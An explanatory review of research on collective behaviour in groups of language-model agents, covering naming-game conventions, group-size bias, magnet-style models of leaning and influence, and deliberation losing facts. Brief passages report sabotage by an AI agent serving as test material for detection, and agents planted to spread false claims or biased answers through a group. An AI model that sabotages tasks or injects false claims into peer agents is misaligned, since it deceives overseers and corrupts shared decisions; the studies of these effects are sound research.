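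In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. People often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting gave the responder 40 points, which makes any offer below 40 worth rejecting. Only a 7B version of DeepSeek's R1 consistently rejected such offers, and it was the only model in the test trained to reason at length. Qwen3 32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human threshold better than the new payoffs. Ashery and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their reply. When they informally tried the ultimatum game in early 2024, most models cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. They chose a game with interchangeable words partly because it has no answer from the literature to recall.

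The setup of Bin Tareaf's naming game may explain why it, too, at first seemed to show recall. The game had 24 agents and ten names, and in five of the models the agents matched in every one of the first twenty games, always on the first name in the list and apparently without negotiating. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program had replaced any unreadable answer with the first name. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent and replaced unreadable answers with random names, the same five models took 75 to 129 games to reach agreement, defined as matches in at least 95% of the last 50 games. The minimal naming game took a median of 2,076 games.

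Even 75 games gives the agents little time to negotiate, because the long run of matches must have started around the 25th game, when the average agent had played about twice. The models still settled on the same names as before, so Bin Tareaf attributes most of the speed to the agents' shared preference for the name itself. This explanation does not apply to Q and M in the original experiment, where single agents showed no clear preference between the letters.

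Like Barrie and Törnberg, Bin Tareaf asked the models whether they recognised the games. The models' answers did not predict how they behaved in any of the games.

Bin Tareaf also rewarded agents for choosing different names, and reports that this did not reverse the tendency to form conventions. He takes this as a sign that the finding is robust. But it also raises doubt about whether the agents were playing the game, because agents playing for points should avoid agreement when differing is rewarded, and even random choices among ten names would differ nine times out of ten. The agents may have been following a familiar script, or they may all have kept choosing a name they already favoured. Repeating this version with Llama 3.1 and the letters Q and M would rule out the second explanation.

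## How does the size of the group change the outcome?

Most of the groups of language models described so far had 24 agents. Flint and colleagues kept the naming game the same and changed the number of agents. They found that a small group may settle on either of two words, but if a large enough group agrees at all, it always agrees on the same word. Quadir, in a summary for City St George's, University of London, reports that the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

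### A table in place of the model

Running a million copies of a large model through thousands of games would take far too much computation, so Flint and colleagues collected the model's word probabilities in advance. Because these probabilities depend only on an agent's memory, the researchers could read them from the model's logits once for each possible memory and store them in a table. In the simulation, an agent looks up its memory in the table, draws a word according to the stored probabilities, and adds the round to its memory. If the memory is full, the oldest round drops out.

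The table is small because there are only two words. The agent and its partner each say one of them, so a round has four possible outcomes, and a memory of $h$ rounds has $4^h$ possible versions. Agents start with no memory and build up to a maximum of $H$ rounds, which makes the total

$$1+4+4^2+\dots+4^H=\frac{4^{H+1}-1}{3}$$

Multiplying the sum by 4 and subtracting the original sum leaves $4^{H+1}-1$, which is three times the sum. For a memory of five rounds, the total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365. With ten words, each round would have 100 outcomes and the table would need more than ten billion entries.

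One run with 1,000 agents and ten population rounds would take 20,000 calls to a live model. Using the table instead, Flint and colleagues could run most conditions 1,000 times. They counted a group as having reached agreement once 98% of its recent games were matches, and stopped any run that had not reached that threshold after 1,000 population rounds.

Flint and colleagues also checked the method against groups of live agents for three combinations of model and word pair. They describe the agreement as close, but they ran only 50 live groups at each size (20 for Llama), and with 50 runs the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points. The earlier comparison of single memories is stronger evidence that the table matches the model.

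### The same leaning, opposite words

The four models were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The eleven word pairs came from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentences used to test models for stereotypes, and covered gender, age, race, sexual orientation and wealth. In groups of 24, the models differed much more than expected from their first choices. For any given pair, Llama groups settled on the same word almost every time. GPT-4o groups had only mild preferences. QwQ agents were close to neutral on their own, but their groups ranged from nearly balanced to strongly biased.

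Llama and GPT-4o groups both amplified a leaning (with "American" and "Mexican"), created one from neutrality ("White" and "African") and reversed one ("straight" and "gay"). The minimal naming game can only amplify a leaning. When Flint and colleagues gave the game's simulated agents each model's own first-choice leaning, its predictions were most accurate for the Phi-4 groups, but even those were far off for five of the eleven pairs.

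First choices are a poor guide to what a group will converge on, most clearly for the pair "her" and "his". All four models had nearly the same initial leaning on this pair, but QwQ and Phi-4 groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his". The game and the words were the same, so the difference must come from how each model responds to earlier rounds.

### Why chance matters less in a large group

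GPT-4o on "White" and "African" shows the effect of size most fully, because Flint and colleagues ran enough simulations to collect 100,000 agreements at each of four sizes. The share that ended on "African" rose from 59.9% with three agents to 100% with 1,000. (The 2025 preprint gave 62.6% for three agents. The other figures did not change.)

Random variation in the first choices can explain most of this rise. If each of $N$ agents says "African" with probability one half, the group's share will typically differ from 50% by $50/\sqrt{N}$ percentage points. Suppose a group ends on "African" whenever that word makes up more than 40% of its first choices. A group of ten will often fall below 40% by chance, but a group of 1,000 almost never will. The fourth column below shows how often each group would stay above 40%, calculated using a bell curve.

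| Agents | Typical scatter in first choices | Runs that ended on "African" | Rough prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 59.9% | 64% |
| 10 | 16 points | 72.0% | 74% |
| 100 | 5 points | 98.1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 100% | 100% |

The 40% is only a value that fits the data, and in a real run chance continues to matter after the first choices. But this one value brings the prediction within four points of the measured result at every group size. The agents need not behave differently in a larger group, since they have the same table of probabilities throughout and only the size of the random swings changes.

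The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. With Llama and the pair "short" and "tall", two agents were enough. With QwQ and the pair "Black" and "White", some runs still ended on the less common word in groups of up to about 10,000. Size can also change the direction of a bias. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more.

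Tanaka found the same shift from luck to near certainty in a version of the game without rewards. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", groups of eight split between the two, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". Tanaka's equations also predict that luck matters less when agents exchange several samples at a time, because several samples represent an agent's leaning more accurately than one.

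The time groups take to agree supports this account. In Tanaka's model, when luck alone breaks the tie, a group ten times as large needs about ten times as many population rounds. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, the typical time grew much more slowly, with the logarithm of the group's size, which suggests that something other than luck was pushing the larger groups towards agreement. In middle-sized groups, some runs ended within a few rounds and others stayed mixed for much longer. Temperature may matter too. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that temperature changed how steeply the time to agreement rose with size in naming games with 50 to 150 agents.

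### The equation for a very large group

In an infinitely large group, chance drops out altogether, because the share of agents that do something equals the probability of doing it. Flint and colleagues used this to write a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of all the others. If $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is currently $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j - x_k$$

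The left side is the rate at which that share changes, with time measured so that each agent plays once per unit on average. The term $-x_k$ subtracts the agents that had memory $k$ and have just played, since a new round replaces their memory. The sum over every pair of memories $i$ and $j$ adds the agents that have memory $k$ after playing. The product $x_i x_j$ is the chance that an agent with memory $i$ meets one with memory $j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that the first agent then ends up with memory $k$.

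We can calculate that last chance from the table. Let $q(i)$ be the probability that an agent with memory $i$ says "White". If memory $k$ is memory $i$ plus one more round, in which the agent said "White" and its partner said "African", then $P_k(i,j) = q(i)\,(1-q(j))$. If no single round can turn $i$ into $k$, the chance is zero. There is one such equation for each memory, and a computer can solve them together.

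A smaller case shows how a large group can end on a word that few of its members chose at first. Suppose that agents choose between X and Y, remember only their last round, and always repeat a word that has just matched. After a mismatch, an agent that said X says X again with probability $a$, and an agent that said Y switches to X with probability $b$. If $f$ is the share of all choices that are X, the equations reduce to

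$$\frac{df}{dt} = (a+b-1)\,f(1-f)$$

If $a+b$ is greater than 1, X's share grows until everyone uses it, whatever the starting mix. The first choices affect only how long this takes.

Now suppose that agents choose Y first 60% of the time, and that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.55. A very large group always ends on X, but a pair ends on Y about 55% of the time, because two agents often match in their first game and that match is more likely to be on Y. A similar change with group size could explain why the Llama reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, although the real agents had 1,365 memories instead of a handful.

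### Stable agreements and their basins

A fixed point is a state in which every $x_k$ stays constant. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point if an agent whose memory holds five matches on a word always says it again. A fixed point is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. For a group that agrees on "African", a disturbance might be one agent hearing a stray "White". The stray word dies out if that agent says "White" less than once, on average, before the disturbance has left its memory, and spreads if the average is more than once.

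To test this, Flint and colleagues calculated the largest eigenvalue for each agreement, which is the rate at which a small disturbance grows. The agreement is stable if this value is negative and unstable if it is positive. The table shows some of the values from the preprint.

| Model and pair | First word | Second word | What large groups do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, White/African | 0.433 | −0.453 | Settle on "African" |
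| GPT-4o, White/African | −0.616 | −0.918 | Settle on "African" |
| Llama 3.1, less/more | 0.207 | 0.169 | Never agree |
| Llama 3.1, old/young | about 0 | 0.048 | Never agree |

Llama and GPT-4o groups both settle on "African", but for different reasons. In Llama groups, the first disturbance ends agreement on "White". A large GPT-4o group that already agreed on "White" would keep using it, but new GPT-4o groups end on "African" because a neutral start lies inside that word's basin of attraction. The 40% in the earlier calculation is a rough guess at where the basin ends.

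In the preprint's values, both agreements are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations, including all eleven pairs for both GPT-4o and Phi-4 but only two for Llama. This helps explain why Llama groups were so one-sided, since for most pairs only one of the two words could last. Both agreements can be stable because the agents remember five rounds. An agent that hears one different word after a run of matches still has good reason to keep using the old word.

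The stability test can be wrong about what a group will do. For Llama and the pair "short" and "tall", it classifies both agreements as stable, yet Passaro and colleagues found that groups of 10,000 freely mixing agents abandoned "short" without any committed agents. The test assumes that agents never switch words after five matches, but softmax gives the other word a small probability even then. If the basin of "short" is very small, a few such slips could take the group out of it.

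### Groups that never agree

When groups of Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable. Small groups still reach agreement by chance, but large groups keep using both words. The same happens with "old" and "young", although agreement on one of these words is unstable and agreement on the other is on the border between stable and unstable. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, no group of 1,000 or more freely mixing agents reached agreement with either pair.

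QwQ groups choosing between "husband" and "wife" show the opposite pattern. Large groups agree reliably, but a few small ones fail. Agreement on one of the words is stable, while agreement on the other is only borderline stable. A small group can drift towards the borderline word and stay near agreement without settling, while a large group moves towards the stable word.

Fixed partners can restore agreement. When Passaro and colleagues gave each Llama agent the same four partners throughout, every run with "old" and "young" ended in agreement, even in groups of 100,000. When they reshuffled the partners before every game, still four per agent, agreement disappeared again. The agents therefore needed to meet the same partners repeatedly. Fixed partners barely helped with "less" and "more", producing agreement in 10% of groups of 1,000 and in none of the larger groups.

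### When every agent sees the whole group

In a second line of research, larger groups were less able to agree. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) started half of the agents with the opinion "k" and half with "z". A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of every other agent's current opinion under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and earned no points. The program also swapped the two letters at random between turns so that a model's preference for one letter would cancel out.

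De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by a number $m$, which is 1 if everyone supports the first opinion, −1 if everyone supports the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

This is softmax for two options with a logit gap of $2\beta m$. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with the atoms around them. The researchers call $\beta$ the majority force. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first opinion, so $m$ is 0.2. An agent with a majority force of 1 chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, so the majority stays about the same size. With a majority force of 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows. With a majority force below 1, the group drifts back towards an even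 split.

Larger groups need a stronger majority force, $\beta$, to reach complete agreement. When almost everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. If each of $N$ agents updates once, about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ of them will dissent, and the group can become unanimous only if this number is below about 1. The majority force therefore has to exceed half the natural logarithm of $N$, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

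For most models, the measured force instead became weaker as the list got longer. The size at which it falls below the required level is the largest group that can be expected to agree in a reasonable time. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Groups of 50 agents agreed in all 20 runs when every agent used GPT-4 Turbo or every agent used Claude 3 Opus, but never with GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku.

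GPT-4o agents that see the whole group have trouble agreeing when there are more than about 80 of them, but in the naming game GPT-4o groups of 100,000 agree every time. The most likely reason is that the agents get different kinds of prompts. In the naming game, the prompt includes at most five rounds, regardless of group size. In the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, it has a line for every other agent, so a larger group changes the question the model gets. Difficulty with long lists is probably not the whole explanation, since the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks at every list length.

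The two teams also set different standards for agreement. Flint and colleagues would accept 990 of 1,000 agents using the same word, since 98% of their games would then match, while De Marzo and colleagues require all 1,000. The lack of rewards may also matter. De Marzo expects that adding goals or rewards would make coordination easier (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*).

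De Marzo and colleagues compare their limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 250 relationships, and conclude that some models coordinate beyond human scale. The comparison is loose because maintaining a friendship is very different from picking a letter after reading a list, and nobody gave people the same task. The 2025 version of the paper also describes the limit as growing "exponentially" with a model's language ability, based on a handful of models. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, uses "rapidly" instead.

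The program kept swapping the letters, so this experiment can show whether a group agrees but not whether it favours one option. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts the finding that larger groups have stronger biases.

### Beyond identical agents and random partners

In their main simulations, Flint and colleagues used copies of one model, gave them two words to choose from, and picked partners at random from the whole group. They ran the three open-weight models in a compressed form that stores each internal number in 4 bits. Compression can shift logits slightly, so the full models might have different leanings, especially where the compressed models had almost no preference between the two words. The overall pattern still held when the researchers changed the temperature, memory length and payoffs.

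In another version of the experiment, agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed biases that their members lacked, and these biases still grew with group size. This version takes much more compute to run, so it was tested on fewer group sizes, and it is not yet clear whether reversal still occurs when agents explain their choices.

Passaro and colleagues reused the same tables to study agents with fixed partners, which changed the usual winner in two pairs. In one of them, "she" and "he", larger groups were more predictable with or without fixed partners, so the effect of the network grew with size. When GPT-4o agents mixed freely, "she" won in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups. When each agent had only four partners, "he" won in 71% of groups of 1,000, 95% of groups of 10,000 and all groups of 100,000.

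Groups usually took longer to agree when agents had fixed partners. With four partners each, QwQ groups took up to 12 times as long as freely mixing ones, but with 16 partners they took no more than 1.8 times as long. An agent's position in the network also affected its influence. Passaro and colleagues studied groups of 10,000 in which a few agents had far more partners than the rest. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn an agreement was about 3% of the group if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they had the fewest partners.

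Mixed groups are harder to simulate because every model needs its own table and each agent may respond differently to the same history. Minegishi and colleagues ran their experiments with live agents, including 2026 models, and the strongest model's label usually won. The network simulations still rely on tables from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so the group sizes at which newer models become predictable remain unknown.

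## How much of a group's agreement is shared leaning and how much is mutual influence?

If ten copies of a model all answer "yes", they may have followed one another, or each may have given the answer it would have given alone. The final count is the same in both cases. Researchers distinguish them by measuring how much an agent's answer changes when the other agents' answers change.

### A model borrowed from magnets

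The tanh formula that De Marzo and colleagues took from the physics of magnets describes only the agents' influence on one another. Physicists can also add an outside field that pushes all the atoms the same way, which corresponds to a leaning that all the agents share. The balance of opinion in a large group then settles where

$$m = \tanh(Jm + h)$$

As before, $m$ runs from −1 to 1, so 0.5 means a split of 75 to 25. Here $h$ is the agents' own leaning and $J$ is their influence on one another, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. The equation is much simpler than the mean-field model of the naming game, which tracks every possible memory.

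The balance $m$ appears on both sides because agents both respond to the group's opinion and produce it. We can find where the group settles by starting with $m = 0$, calculating the right-hand side, putting the result back in, and repeating. With $h = 0.05$ and no influence ($J = 0$), 52.5% of agents choose the favoured option in every round. With the same $h$ and $J = 1.2$, the share is also 52.5% in the first round, but it rises to 55.5%, 59% and 63% over the next three and settles at about 86%.

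| Influence ($J$) | No leaning ($h = 0$) | Slight leaning ($h = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 67% |
| 1.2 | 83% for one option or the other | 86% |

When $J$ is below 1, influence magnifies a leaning but cannot produce agreement without one. Above 1, influence alone can sustain agreement. At 1.2, a group with no leaning still reaches 83% agreement, and chance decides which option wins. The slight leaning adds only three points to that figure but usually decides the winner. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a percentage of such a group's agreement to the leaning, because influence explains most of the agreement's size and the leaning explains most of its direction.

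A group does not always settle on the option its members lean towards. In the example with $J = 1.2$, a group that starts with less than about 35% for the favoured option gets stuck with only 25% for it. If ten agents make their first choices alone, they will start that low about 13% of the time.

Agents with a strong leaning ($h = 0.92$) and no influence on one another ($J = 0$) could also produce a final figure of 86%. Estimating $h$ and $J$ therefore requires a record of what each agent saw before it answered.

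### Yes or no on a grid

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) collected such a record from copies of a model on a square grid. Each agent was in a "yes" or "no" state and could see its four nearest neighbours' states. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random and asked which state it would like to have. The experiments used three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B) and grids of 100 to 1,225 agents.

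De Nobili then fitted the log-odds of a "yes" to

$$2(h + Jk)$$

where $k$ is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours. When the neighbours are evenly split, $k$ is 0 and only the leaning remains. $J$ is now the influence of a single neighbour. The last two columns below follow from the fitted values.

| Model and temperature | Leaning ($h$) | Influence per neighbour ($J$) | "Yes" with neighbours split | "Yes" with all four saying "yes" |
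|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, lowest tested | 2.8 | 0.35 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, low | 2.7 | about 0 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Mistral 7B, 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 93% | 97–99% |

De Nobili stresses that Llama's leaning is about eight times as strong as the influence of one neighbour. Four neighbours together can have half as much influence as the leaning. Even so, a Llama agent surrounded by four "no" neighbours would say "yes" 94% of the time, and agents that ignored their neighbours would say it 99.6% of the time. Nearly all of the agreement at that temperature therefore comes from the leaning.

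A group can resemble a magnet even when its members don't influence each other. As the Phi-4-mini grids got larger, the swings in their balance of opinion grew at the rate physicists expect from a two-dimensional magnet, although the fitted influence between members was about zero. De Nobili treats the match as a coincidence.

In half of the runs, the program swapped "yes" and "no" throughout. If a model leans towards the word "yes", the swap should give mirror-image results, and it roughly did for Llama and Phi-4-mini. Mistral's balance was close to 1 in the ordinary runs but only about −0.5 in the swapped ones. De Nobili attributes this to Mistral's strong leaning, but a strong leaning should also give mirror-image results, so something else in the set-up probably affected Mistral's figures.

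The question also gave the agents no reason to match each other. In the naming game, where matching earned points, agents running on the larger Llama 3.1 70B followed their partners much more readily. De Nobili reports that changing the prompt can greatly shift the balance between leaning and influence, so the fitted values describe how a model responds to one question, not a fixed trait of the model.

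De Nobili correctly concludes that when the leaning dominates, many agreeing copies are no better evidence than one copy asked many times. The paper also suggests that agreement becomes informative once influence is strong enough, but this doesn't follow. In the magnet model, agents that strongly influence each other but have no leaning still agree, and chance determines which answer they agree on. Agreement is good evidence when the agents make different mistakes or know different things, and neither the leaning $h$ nor the influence $J$ measures that.

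### Adding a known leaning

Okawa controlled the leaning by adding a fixed amount to the score of one option's token. In groups of 11 copies, each agent first answered alone, then received the others' latest answers and updated its own, for six rounds in all. In one task, the agents chose between the symbols O and I. The study used 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3.

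In Okawa's version of the equation, the balance in the next round is

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{\lambda z\, m_t + h}{T}\right)$$

where $z$ is the number of other agents that each agent sees, $\lambda$ is the influence of each one, and $T$ is the temperature. The leaning $h$ now includes the added amount. Lowering the temperature strengthens the leaning and the influence together. As the equation predicts, groups at low temperature became almost unanimous even when the added bias was small, and groups at high temperature did not.

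However, unanimity at low temperature is weak evidence of influence. With a leaning of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1, 98% of agents would choose the same option without seeing anyone else's answer. A better test is to show each agent fewer of the others' answers, which would make no difference if the agents only followed their own leaning. When Okawa did this with the O and I task, the groups became less lopsided.

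Okawa also estimated leaning and influence from how each group's balance changed between rounds. On a task about gender, the Llama models and one version of Qwen3 had almost no leaning and a clear tendency to follow the group, so influence must account for most of their agreement. DeepSeek V3 followed the group most strongly and also had a leaning. The GPT models had negative influence, meaning their agents tended to move away from the majority, so any agreement among them on this task would have to come from their leaning. This fits poorly with Okawa's use of GPT-4.1 Nano as a main example of groups amplifying a small bias. The paper does not calculate what percentage of any model's agreement came from leaning or from influence.

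Agreement was weaker in groups that mixed different models. In groups of three copies of the same model at a temperature of 1.2, the average share choosing a given option ranged from 15% to 75%, depending on the model and the added bias. In groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, it ranged from 25% to 60%. Okawa closely predicted the results for the mixed groups using values fitted to the groups of copies.

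### Did discussion strengthen the stereotype?

The gender task used 33 short scenarios, each with two jobs to assign, such as coordinating security and arranging food and drinks. Each agent gave the first job to either Jane or John. Groups became lopsided under the same conditions as with O and I, but Okawa measured only the size of the imbalance. A group that gave every first job to Jane would score the same as one that always followed the stereotype. The researchers had also added the artificial bias to the name "Jane", so they caused part of the imbalance themselves. The experiment therefore cannot show whether discussion made the assignments more stereotyped.

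Borah and Mihalcea (2024) wrote the scenarios used in *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, which reports that stereotyped assignments always increased after the agents interacted. Every model had a bias score of about 0.5 or more in its first responses, so discussion added to an existing leaning. Training the models on examples with and without bias reduced the effect, as did prompting the agents to reflect on their answers.

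*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports a later experiment with much larger effects, in which communication could more than triple the strength of stereotypes and spread bias to over 80% of the agents. These are its most extreme results, so a typical group would show smaller effects. The two papers support the view that discussion can strengthen a stereotype, but both are at least a year old, and Okawa's newer test does not settle the question.

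### What a discussion keeps and what it loses

The magnet model reduces each agent to one of two answers, but agents in a discussion also pass on facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked both the answers and the facts. It used 710 personal conflicts from Reddit whose readers had disagreed about who was wrong, and 1,044 disputed questions from news stories. GPT-5 broke the background to each case into short facts and marked the ones that mattered most. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, "yes" or "no", then joined three rounds of discussion. All agents in a group were copies of the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen 3.5 Flash.

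Wan and colleagues gave the agents opposing answers, but the answers converged. To find out whether the groups were returning to the model's own view, the researchers gave the same model the full background and asked it directly. The group's majority matched that answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the topic, and which agents could see each other.

That is a moderate match, since a coin toss would match half the time. The model's own view may not explain all of it. If the group and the model each said "yes" to 70% of the questions, they would match 58% of the time even if their answers were otherwise unrelated. They also drew on the same facts, which could lead both to the same answer without any prior leaning. The results suggest that a model's own view influences the group but often does not decide the outcome.

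Agents stopped mentioning important facts as their answers converged. The table shows the share of important facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds, in groups where every agent saw all the others' posts.

| Model | Reddit conflicts | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78% | 72% |

Specific details were more likely to disappear than general statements. In one of the conflicts, a woman planned to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport before an expensive trip. One agent's first post argued that she was wrong and mentioned that the passport had expired in May 2018. Two rounds later, the agent was writing about balancing support with accountability and no longer mentioned the date. By the end, it had reversed its verdict, and the group had kept 40% of the facts.

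Most of this loss came from interaction. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their posts three times without seeing anyone else's, their coverage of the important facts in the news questions fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 points when they talked. Once the discussion began, an agent's prompt contained its own last post and the others' posts but not its original facts, so a fact that every agent left out could not be recovered. A system that kept the original facts in every prompt might lose much less.

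Wan and colleagues also planted false claims, which separates influence from shared leaning more clearly because the other agents would not have invented those claims themselves. GPT-4.1 identified every such claim as false when given the whole news article. But when one agent in a group argued for the claim, 59% of the groups' final outputs contained it, and 37% of the other agents repeated it.

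Discussion could also lead to the wrong verdict. Groups were wrong on 19% of the conflicts on which people largely agreed and that a single model with the full background had judged correctly. This comparison could only make discussion look worse, because it left out the cases that the single model got wrong and a group might have corrected. The researchers had also assigned some agents the wrong answer at the start.

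Instructing agents to hold on to their views preserved more disagreement but few extra facts. A mix of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts in the news questions, compared with 36% for a mix of three GPT models. Most of this advantage probably came from including two models that lose fewer facts, since the three models kept an average of 56% when each discussed only with its own copies. Wan and colleagues instead credit the diversity of the group.

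### Why different models gained and copies did not

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* that discussion made groups more accurate. Each group contained three small models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The models first answered alone, then exchanged chat messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds, until they agreed on an answer.

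| Task | Cases | Result of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the number of plastic disks in a jar | 14 photographs | Average squared error fell from 0.195 to 0.164 |
| Rating papers submitted to a machine-learning conference | 100 papers | Small but statistically clear improvement |
| Spotting hidden sabotage by an AI agent | 25 transcripts with sabotage | More accurate in 19 |
| Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup | 44 group winners and matches | More accurate in 31 |

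Each gain is measured against the average of the models' first answers, so it goes beyond what simple averaging would give. The jar errors are on a logarithmic scale, and the change means that a typical estimate went from being wrong by a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. When the models saw each other's estimates of the disks but could not talk, they improved less. In the sabotage task, the highest average suspicion for any harmless transcript was 2.7 out of 10 before discussion and 2.8 after, so discussion did not simply make the models more suspicious of everything.

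Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues then formed groups of three copies of the same model, using all 14 photographs and 20 of the papers. None of the three models gained significantly from discussion among its own copies on either task, while mixed groups of the same size did. The contrast is clear for the jar but weaker for the papers, where the p-value was 0.023 for the mixed groups and 0.098 for copies of Claude.

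Shared errors are the most likely explanation. If $b$ is the error that all copies of a model have in common and $s$ is the random scatter in their answers, the expected squared error of an average over $n$ copies is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

With $b = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$, one copy has an expected squared error of 0.20. Averaging three copies lowers it to 0.173, but no number of copies can get below 0.16 because averaging removes only the scatter. Discussion could reduce the shared part if one agent noticed something the others had missed, but copies tend to miss the same things. If every copy overlooks the disks at the back of the jar, none will mention them. Different models are more likely to make different mistakes, so one can correct another.

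Mixed groups might also have improved because the weaker models shifted toward the best model's answers, which could not happen among copies. The best single model did beat the mixed groups on three of the four tasks (Gemini on the jar and the World Cup, Claude on the papers). Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues reply that nobody could have known in advance which model would be best. That is a good reason to use a mixed group for a new kind of problem, but for a recurring task, a user could test each model on past cases and use the best one alone.

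The agents in these groups could see the photograph, paper or transcript again at every stage, while those in *The Deliberative Illusion* had only each other's posts to work from. This may be why discussion helped here, while the groups in that paper lost so much. All three models were small, and it is unknown whether stronger ones would gain as much.

### Decisions about people

Few experiments test groups of models on decisions that affect people, such as hiring or lending, and the most detailed ones use old records, so no real applicant was affected. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) used data on German borrowers and on incomes in the United States. Groups of three different models, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, predicted who would default on a loan or who earned more than $50,000. They discussed each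 case until they agreed or reached the limit of five rounds.

Discussion usually narrowed the gap in accuracy between men and women slightly. Compared with a member working alone, the median fall was 3% for incomes and 8% for loans. But in one in twenty comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for incomes and 45% for loans. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from its members.

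Their examples are less conclusive than that. In one group, the members' accuracy gaps between men and women on incomes were 0.108 to 0.115, and the group's was about 0.135. The test covered 488 people, and if a third of them were women, as in the full dataset, three or four changed answers about women could produce the whole difference. The largest percentage increases are also hard to interpret, because when a member's own gap was close to zero, even a small change is a large percentage of it. A gap in accuracy also does not show which sex the errors favoured.

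A more direct test of influence runs the same group twice, once normally and once with a planted answer. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen and Gemma models that predicted income, reoffending and hospital readmission. They replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed. The most decisions changed when agents were arranged in a chain, and fewer changed when all agents saw each other's answers. This is compatible with Okawa's finding that more connections strengthen agreement. In a chain, the next agent may see only the planted answer, while an agent in a fully connected group sees it among several others.

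Some models adopted the planted bias, some moved away from it, and others changed many decisions without favouring either direction. Chataigner and colleagues found that standard fairness measures could hide these changes, because decisions that moved in opposite directions cancelled out. The planted answer could therefore lead to different decisions for two people without changing the overall figures.

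For hiring, Chataigner and colleagues describe work by Ganesh and others in which a bias introduced through an agent's prompt continued to affect decisions after the researchers removed it. This shows that influence can last, but not how much bias would arise if nobody introduced it. To separate shared leaning from mutual influence, researchers could adapt the design of *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), in which single models choose between two versions of a résumé, shown in both orders, with the same qualifications but with hints of the applicant's background added to one. The same agents could choose alone, have their choices combined by vote, and then discuss. The choices made alone would show the leaning, and the difference between the vote and the discussion would show the influence.

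## Do groups of models make more utilitarian judgements than single models?

People more readily approve of harming a few to help many when they are in a group than when they are alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift in six language models, and they call it a utilitarian boost. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results overall. The rival view, deontology, holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm.

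### The boost in people

In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) asked people in groups of four or five to judge moral dilemmas. Each person judged alone, then the group discussed the case and gave a joint verdict, and then each person judged alone again. The joint verdicts were more utilitarian than the combined individual judgements from either before or after the discussion, so at least part of the increase did not last when people judged alone again.

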